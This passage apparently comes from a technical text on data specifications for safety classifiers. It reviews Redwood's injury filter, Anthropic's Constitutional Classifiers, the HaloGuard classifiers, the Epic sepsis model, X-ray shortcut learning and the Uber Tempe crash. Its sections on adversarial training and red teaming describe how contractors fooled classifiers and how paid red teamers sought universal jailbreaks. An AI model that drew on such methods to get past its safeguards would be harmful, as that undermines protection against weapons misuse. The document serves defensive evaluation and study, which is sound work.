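The labelling rule was fairly precise. A sentence counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, and a separate document covered edge cases. But deciding which reading is most natural takes judgement, so the target is not precisely specified. Ziegler and colleagues therefore could not prove anything about the classifier and relied on human labels throughout.

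Labellers of the training data could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The team wanted a cautious classifier, so it treated every "unsure" as an injury. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test labels, labellers of the test data could answer only "yes" or "no". Doubtful sentences were therefore labelled differently in the test than in training. This mattered little for ordinary stories, where two labellers disagreed on only 0.39% of the test sentences, but they disagreed on 10.2% of the sentences that people had written to fool the classifier.

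The data came from several sources. The percentages give the share that labellers marked as injurious.

| Source | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story continuations | 166,210 (10%) | 102,297 (5%) | 100,033 (2.4%) |
| Examples written by hand to fool the classifier | 1,492 (46%) | 253 (47%) | none |
| Automatic rewordings of those examples | 12,514 (21%) | 1,734 (23%) | none |
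| Examples rewritten with software tools to fool the classifier | 4,904 (62%) | 1,513 (67%) | 1,584 (84%) |

Injuries are rare in ordinary stories, so the team selected training passages likely to lead to one. It did not select the ordinary test set this way, so only 2.4% of the sentences in that set contain an injury.

The classifier estimates the probability that each sentence involves an injury, and the team rejected every sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This threshold also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which did almost no harm because the language model could write another. People preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. That rejection rate would be too high for most uses, such as a malware scanner that has to let harmless programs run, and Ziegler and colleagues accept that other important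 tasks will not be as easy.

With this threshold, even the first version of the classifier reduced the rate of injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%. It accepted two of the 2,447 injurious sentences in the test set and about 73,000 sentences in all, so about 0.0027% of the sentences it accepted were injurious. The published figure is slightly higher because it gives more weight to story openings for which the classifier rejects most continuations.

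Two misses are very little evidence from which to estimate such a small rate. At 95% confidence, the miss rate could be as high as 0.26%, about three times the measured 0.08%. Ziegler and colleagues give a range of 0 to 0.007% for the rate of injuries after filtering, and warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger. Judgment calls in labelling also add uncertainty. One of the two missed sentences mentions a character who has died, which is clearly an injury under the rule. The other mentions someone's past life, which implies a death only if the reader thinks about it. If the labellers had not counted that sentence as an injury, the estimated failure rate would have been roughly half as high.

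### What adversarial training added

The team then tried *adversarial training*, searching for inputs that a classifier gets wrong and adding them to its training data. Contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier passed, first by hand and later with software that helped them find its weak points. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept the training set at 166,210 examples by removing an ordinary example for each adversarial one they added.

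On ordinary stories, the final classifier also missed two of the 2,447 injuries, so the test could not show any difference. Contractors using the tools took about twice as long to fool it as to fool the first version. Most of the examples made to fool earlier versions failed against the final one, while examples made to fool the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that the training removed weaknesses without creating many new ones.

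Doubling an attacker's work is useful, but attackers needed little time to begin with. At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone reading accepted sentences at random would have to read about 33,000 to find one that described an injury. Contractors collecting training data needed only 13 minutes per successful example, and 22 minutes after the team had retrained the classifier once. The low average error rate was almost useless for predicting how quickly a person could find a failure.

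### Redwood's reassessment

In September 2022 Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, published a reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He writes that the tone of Redwood's original announcement was "too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Failures still appeared in random samples, and adversarial training had not lowered their rate or removed the worst ones.

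After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tools to produce a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass. Any labeller would have marked this as an injury, so disputed labels don't explain the miss.

The training data contained few examples like it. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, such as a remark implying that somebody had killed a person the day before. dmz does not blame the contractors, who had followed their instructions. The team had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury barely noticeable. The instructions were in effect part of the data specification, and they required injurious examples that fooled the classifier, but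 not examples of the failures that would matter most. Anyone writing a specification for a real harm would need to state how severe and explicit the examples must be, and pay people accordingly.

The collected data had another gap because the team updated the classifier only once while gathering examples with its best tools, so contractors could keep using tactics that had already worked. dmz suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these examples. The rules "be suspicious of text that looks like a contractor's rewrite" and "detect injuries" fit such data about equally well. Retraining after every small batch would have blocked those tactics and forced contractors to cover more kinds of sentence.

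The classifier may also have been too weak to learn from its training data. It had 304 million parameters, and at an ordinary 50% threshold, which was less cautious than the team's own, it classified as harmless more than 99% of the validation examples made with the tools, though people had labelled most of them injurious. In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope reported that the much larger GPT-3 recognised the sentence about the exploding eyes as injurious if it went through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, since the sentence was built to fool a different model, and that the relevant question is how easily the same tools would find a failure in GPT-3. Adversarial examples built against one classifier are therefore much less useful for testing its replacement.

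dmz's last criticism concerns the task itself. A filter that must catch every implied injury can fail simply because it doesn't understand a sentence. A larger model would understand more, but that improvement would reveal little about whether a capable AI system avoids harm that it does understand, which was what Redwood wanted to study. dmz suggests counting only vividly described injuries and training the language model itself not to write them. A weak model would then hardly ever fail, because it could describe an injury vividly only by chance. For someone who operates a malware scanner, the distinction matters less, since a missed program does the same damage whatever the reason for the miss. But the definition of the harm still determines which failures end up in the data, and Redwood's definition filled the data with failures of comprehension.

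The team thought many of its own choices could explain the result, so it did not regard the project as proof that the approach fails. It moved from a target that needed human judgement to simpler, precisely specified tasks that a program can check automatically.

### Anthropic's threat model in written categories

Unlike Redwood, which had chosen its harm for convenience, Anthropic started from a harm it wanted to prevent, in which someone without scientific training uses a language model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) work out what such a person would need from the model. Its answers must be reliably correct, because non-experts cannot check scientific claims. It must also help with the vast majority of the many distinct problems involved, and do so in detail, because general knowledge is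 not enough.

The team therefore wants to prevent a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards on nearly every question in a domain. This requirement is about attackers and their strategies, as in the earlier case of a person who needs ten answers, so a filter could meet it while letting some individual harmful answers through.

The team wrote a list, which it calls a constitution, of content to block and content to allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The harmless categories also include requests that are bad for other reasons, such as help with counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons. Classifiers built from a model that had already learned to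 refuse harmful requests did worse than classifiers built from one that had not, probably because they retained that model's broader concept of harm.

A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category, and the team translated and reworded them to produce more examples. Each example gets its label from the category it was written for, so nobody has to read it. The team can therefore respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new data, but the labels are accurate only if the model follows its instructions. In one case the team left out a set of machine-written "harmless" examples because they were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the boundary less clear.

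Adding training data generated from the harmless categories improved the classifier's robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the training set already contained a general pool of ordinary text. This is probably because engineers set the classifier's threshold by how many false positives they can tolerate. A classifier that has not learned to recognise harmless chemistry needs a lenient threshold to avoid blocking it, which lets more attacks through.

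### A red-team test with a pass mark

To test the system, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. Such a test is called *red teaming*. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). They had to get answers to ten questions about dangerous materials. The team built a marking scheme for each question from answers written by a model without safeguards. A participant's answer passed if it earned at least half the marks of a typical answer from that model. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

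None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. The choice of questions affects the result, because some were much harder than others: as few as four reports passed on one question, and more than 30 passed on another. One report at first seemed to pass on all ten because a bug kept sending text to the user for a short while after the classifier had raised the alarm.

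Sharma and colleagues believe that the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the marking scheme and that their answers were less useful than the scores imply, which would make the system look weaker than it was. But the test may also have overstated the system's strength. Participants got paid as soon as they reached half marks, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks, and real attackers may be more skilled or more patient.

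To connect the scores with the harm, Sharma and colleagues calculate an attacker's chance of completing a long process in which every step must succeed. With an unguarded model, each step has a 95% chance of success. With the classifiers, they assume a 60% chance of getting an equally good answer and a 40% chance of getting a half-detailed one, which succeeds half the time. For 50 steps, they find that the safeguards reduce the chance of success about 100,000-fold. The reduction is this large mainly because the process is long. Under the same assumptions, each step's chance falls from 95% to 77%, which over ten steps is only an eightfold reduction. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak would violate that assumption. Sharma and colleagues present it as an illustration only.

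### The price in false positives

The system that withstood the red team refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, too much for any company to offer it as a product. The team had knowingly put robustness first. It later built a second system, limited to chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and more categories of harmless content. That system raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and needed 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%.

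No single system produced both results. People spent thousands of hours attacking the system with the 44% refusal rate, while the evidence for the practical system came from automated attacks. An improved version for the original set of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better than the prototype on attacks saved from the red-team exercise. Participants had designed those attacks against the prototype, so the comparison probably overstates the newer version's advantage.

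An average over all traffic also hides which users are wrongly flagged most often. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are written to challenge experts. Most people never ask such questions, so the overall rate stays low, but a working chemist could find the system very frustrating. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones had not learned enough chemistry.

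*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a newer model, with refusals of standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and of exam questions that every medical student sees. The refusal rates were well above the average of under 5% of sessions that Anthropic reports for its biology and chemistry safeguard. The evaluators had access only to the model's answers, so they could not tell whether that safeguard caused the refusals.

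### The 2026 successor

The original design used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and attackers eventually found ways past the pair. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. They then split the work into stages to save compute. In the final system, a classifier that uses very little compute checks the guarded model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. The system combines the two scores to make its decision.

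On a collection of earlier attacks, the scores of the low-compute and high-compute classifiers were less correlated than those of two separate language models trained for the task, and combining the low-compute and high-compute classifiers stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. The training data were the same, so the difference seems to come from the information the low-compute classifier uses.

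Red teamers tested four versions, this time with eight questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-team queries | Jailbreaks that passed on all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
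| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust, with one high-risk jailbreak in 1,736 hours of red teaming. The counts are too small to establish this. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage version, 198,000 queries would produce at most one such jailbreak about 48% of the time. If it were only as robust as the oldest version, that would still happen about 12% of the time. The organisers also changed half the questions and the payment rules between campaigns. The compute saving is far better established, as the final system uses about 3.5% as much compute as the oldest one.

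Most of the fall in false positives came before the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. At 0.05%, a chatbot with 10 million requests a day would still refuse 5,000 of them.

The paper's most informative result may be in a footnote, which reports that experts working outside the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. No participant in the programme had found one. If a threat model includes patient experts, the test therefore needs to employ such experts for long enough. The earlier figures on time also support this. In the 2025 test, the average active participant spent about 26 hours. Against the rebuilt version of that design, the four jailbreaks that passed on all eight questions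 took 27 hours each on average, and the one against the single-exchange classifier took 100 hours.

### Matched harmful and harmless pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two classifiers released for public download in July 2026. Their developers, at the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute in India, adopted Anthropic's idea of generating training data from written categories but took it much further. The constitution they wrote has 2,940 subcategories, covering both harmless topics and harms such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. The classifiers read only the user's request, not the model's answer.

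The developers wanted to stop the classifier from relying on alarming words. If every training example that mentions an accelerant is a request for help with arson, "flag the word accelerant" fits the data as well as the intended rule. They therefore paired each harmful subcategory with a harmless one that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary but has a different purpose. The counterpart to arson is fire investigation, where people also discuss accelerants and points of ignition.

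A rule that uses only the shared words gives both halves of a pair the same answer, so it gets exactly one wrong. The pair therefore rules out that shortcut, as the signed program that encrypts files did for the three-feature scanner. But pairs rule out only shortcuts based on features that their writers thought to hold constant. If the harmless halves were always more polite or better spelled, a classifier could learn that difference instead. The developers tried to prevent this by modelling both halves on the style of real requests and applying the same format changes to both.

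They had already found one shortcut of this kind. In an early version, they translated only the harmful examples into other languages, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger. It rated a Chinese sentence about the nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. Translating both examples in each pair removed the pattern.

The released data set has 1,259,451 examples. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful category, and 17% are everyday requests. The examples are less varied than the total suggests, because 779,141 of them are translations. The matching is also less complete than the description "exhaustive" suggests. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart, but only 231,231 individual records are linked to a partner in the pool the developers used to assemble the release.

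An example, its partner and all their translations and variations go together into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the classifier might be trained on a harmful request and tested on its harmless partner, where it could score well by remembering the topic.

Checking the labels was hardest in the languages with the least data. The developers used a language model to check that each translated harmful request was still harmful. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The developers turned this check off for Amharic and some other African languages and relied on simpler filters, so label quality in those languages is less certain.

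On seven public tests, the smaller classifier missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger classifier missed 7.7% of harmful requests, and *HaloGuard 1.0* gives its rate of wrongly flagging harmless ones as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another. Both did better on average than the other downloadable classifiers in the comparison, including one more than 30 times the size of the smaller classifier.

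The developers argue that most of the apparent misses are errors in the tests' labels. This is plausible because audits have often found such errors, but the reviewers judged each case by HaloGuard's own constitution. A classifier trained on a set of rules will tend to look accurate when judged by those same rules. Even if three quarters of the apparent misses were labeling errors, the smaller model would still miss about 2.5% of harmful requests. That rate may be acceptable for a first filter backed by other safeguards, but it is far too high for preventing a rare catastrophe.

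### What each project could claim

The headline figures measure different events, and the difference matters more than their size.

| System | What the test counted | Result | Cost in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury filter, first version | Injurious sentences passed | 2 of 2,447 | About 25% of harmless sentences |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 prototype | People who found a universal jailbreak | 0 of about 183 | About 44% of all traffic refused |
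| Final 2026 system | High-risk jailbreaks found | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.05% of all traffic refused |
| HaloGuard, smaller version | Harmful test requests passed | 9.5% | 4.3% of harmless requests |

Only Redwood drew its test cases at random from the inputs the filter would meet, so only its result is an error rate in the sense of the PAC bound. That rate applies to ordinary stories, and the sentence found in 40 minutes shows that it is a poor guide to how the filter performs against an attacker. Anthropic's 2025 test measured something closer to the harm. By the rule of three, its result supports the claim that fewer than about 1.6% of similar participants would have succeeded with similar effort. This is a modest finding for so large a test, and it applies to a system that blocked too much to be usable.

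The number of jailbreaks per query in the 2026 test can't be interpreted this way, because attackers learn from each attempt and the 198,000 queries are therefore not independent trials. HaloGuard's figures are averages over seven collections of requests that other people assembled for their own purposes. The averages help in choosing between downloadable filters, but an operator concerned about a particular threat would need the miss rate on requests related to that threat.

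## Failures of deployed classifiers traced to their data

Tests before release cover only the conditions that the testers thought of or could reproduce. Once a classifier is in use, hospitals, accident investigators and regulators sometimes discover how it performs in other conditions. In a few cases, they have traced its failures to the training data or to how the developers defined the target.

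### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the health-record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a model that estimates every 15 minutes how likely each patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so the model alerts staff when its estimate for a patient passes a threshold.

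Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. That is a lot of data for a logistic regression, which only has to learn a weight for each risk factor. The main problems were in the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes two of them. Epic counted every case a hospital had billed as sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

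The model's target therefore included only sepsis that clinicians had recognised, dated to when they recognised it. The model's inputs also included antibiotics. The rules "this patient is developing sepsis" and "a doctor already suspects sepsis" fit such labels about equally well, but only the first is useful to the doctor.

Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to the government's and leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. They found an AUC of 0.63.

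| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. In only 183 of the 843 cases it caught had the patient not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

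Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Epic objected, among other things, that the researchers had used a low alert threshold, although it was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than the two thirds of cases it already missed. Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

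Later studies support this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. One used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and found an AUC of 0.83, as good as Epic had claimed. In the other, by Kamran and colleagues, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before treatment began, which is when a warning would help most.

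The labels don't explain everything. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sudden changes in the mix of patients may matter too. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, within a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many.

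### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It learns from the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria, which require a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Each health system can also retrain the model on data from its own patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Across the health systems, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital has to set it from its own data.

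These figures leave out some of the patients who most need a fast response. In the first hour of care, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so the study excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria before then. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

The new labels still depend on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, an infection counts only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis therefore counts as not having it, and a model's correct alarm for that patient would count as a false positive.

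Dutta and colleagues ran the new version of the sepsis model at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing its scores to staff, and compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The number of sepsis cases among 198,494 encounters was 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366, depending on the definition, and the corresponding AUC was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94. Sepsis is thus not a precisely specified target, and an accuracy figure means little unless the definition is given.

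It is less clear whether the new version still relies on doctors' suspicions. Using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in the AUC when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison and found a drop of at most 0.03. They also report that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the old one.

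### X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a different fault in chest X-ray classifiers that they had built to study the method, not to treat patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, then tested the networks on new X-rays from both places and from a hospital network in Indiana.

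Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but in only about 1% of the NIH ones. Across the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs, would have an AUC of 0.861.

| Test X-rays | AUC of the network trained on both hospitals |
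|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did no better on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone than on Indiana's, so unfamiliar X-rays do not seem to explain the fall from 0.931 to 0.815. Recognising the hospital helps only when a test mixes hospitals with different rates of pneumonia. False alarms would be a serious problem for a screening programme. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the mixed test and 77% of those in Indiana.

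Another network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

To test whether differences in the rate of pneumonia caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of equal size, each with an overall rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the mixed test and 0.732 in Indiana. When they raised the rate to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and lowered it to 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the fall there could be partly due to chance, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large for chance to explain. Unlike the seed-to-seed variation in other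 medical models, this failure would probably appear in every retrained copy, because the wrong cue helps predict pneumonia in the training data.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained classifiers on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The rule "an image is positive if it comes from the first collection" fits all of these labels.

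DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 classifiers did well on held-out X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They then edited the images to find out what the classifiers were using. Pasting in the left-or-right marker from a positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than pasting in a random patch of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections had posed differently.

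Classifiers trained on the Valencia X-rays also did well on images from their own collections and badly on the others, even though the positive and negative images came from one region. The positives and negatives still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

A test at a new hospital can miss such shortcuts too. Both of DeGrave and colleagues' data sets, for example, had the difference in how patients were positioned, so a classifier that relied on it could score well on either. They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease.

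### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car's system had to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predict where it would go. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence.

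| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
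| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for jaywalkers. The system did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk an explicit goal, such as crossing the road, although it could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and tracked their speed.

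A second fault made the misclassification much more harmful. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. A system that kept her earlier positions might have predicted her path even without identifying what she was.

These faults in perception and prediction were only part of the cause. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden braking after false alarms. Uber also designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that equipment avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations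 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber relied on a human operator to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and weak state oversight. The NTSB described a gap in the design but did not establish whether the classifier's training data had a similar gap.

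Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had ended in a death, the rule of three would support only the claim that fewer than one trip in about 17,000 is fatal. Uber's test cars had also been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but none of these involved a car hitting a pedestrian.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the faults behind this crash, but weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual road users, since the engineers already knew the case they were testing.

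### Recalls of AI medical devices

Investigations like these can establish how a failure happened, and in the X-ray studies an experiment confirmed the cause. But investigations cannot show how common such failures are, because people usually investigate only after noticing something wrong. Recall records cover many products, so they come closer to measuring frequency.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of these records for 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 were for delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared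 in the same way.

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through a procedure that does not require a patient trial. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, which covers 903 devices, also links missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall.

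Companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways, so this doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls. Devices from publicly traded companies made up 53% of the total but 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that large companies sell more units, so users have more chances to notice a fault.

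The figure of 60 recalled devices in 950 is also not a failure rate, because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed and software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls. The categories don't distinguish between wrong diagnoses caused by unrepresentative training data, bad labels and ordinary programming bugs. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

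### Which failures a data specification would have caught

A written data specification would probably have helped most with the sepsis model. A rule defining onset by the patient's condition, not by a doctor's orders, would have excluded Epic's labels before anyone trained a model on them. According to Singh, the weakness of billing codes was already well known. The specification would also have needed a method for finding sepsis that no doctor treated, probably by paying doctors to review a sample of patients' records.

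A specification for the X-ray classifiers could have required every hospital to supply both positive and negative images in similar proportions. The COVID-19 collections would not have met this requirement. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the two tests disappeared when pneumonia rates were equal, but the AUC of about 0.74 showed how little the network could learn from the lungs in a data set of that size.

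Engineers can also check a data set for shortcuts before they use it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of cue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a network separates positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the labels are linked to that cue. The networks found both cues in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but in none of three collections curated by medical professionals. The check covers only cues for which someone has built a detector.

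In Tempe, requiring tests of the car with people crossing away from crosswalks, including people pushing bicycles, would probably have exposed both the missing category of behaviour and the discarded tracking history. It would not have prevented the operator's inattention or restored the disabled emergency braking.

Requirements like these are easy to write after a failure. Engineers could have foreseen jaywalking, but some cues are much harder to anticipate. At Mount Sinai, a network identified with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues found the reason only by looking through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

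## How engineers derive data specifications from hazards and threats

A requirement written after a failure covers the failure that happened. To write requirements in advance, engineers start from the harm and work towards the data. For a car that must brake by itself when a pedestrian is in its way, the steps are:

1. Name the harm and its cause. The car may hit someone because its classifier did not recognise a pedestrian, or a car behind may hit it because it braked for nothing.
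2. Describe the inputs that this cause can produce. Here they are camera images of roads, in all the conditions where the system may operate.
3. List the factors that vary between these inputs and might change the classifier's answer, such as distance, lighting and clothing.
4. Decide which values and combinations of these factors the data must include, how many examples of each, and how people must label doubtful cases, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van.
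5. Set an error requirement for each region, meaning each group of inputs that matters separately, such as "children less than 50 metres away".
6. Test every region on data that played no part in training.

An engineer who starts at step 4, with whatever images are available, cannot tell which ones are missing. Failures at step 6 often reveal a factor that step 3 left out, so engineers usually go through the steps more than once.

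### The York method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) turns these steps into a method for building a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The method, developed at the University of York, has six stages: defining what the classifier contributes to the system's safety, writing its safety requirements, preparing the data, training the classifier, verifying it on separate data, and testing it inside the complete system.

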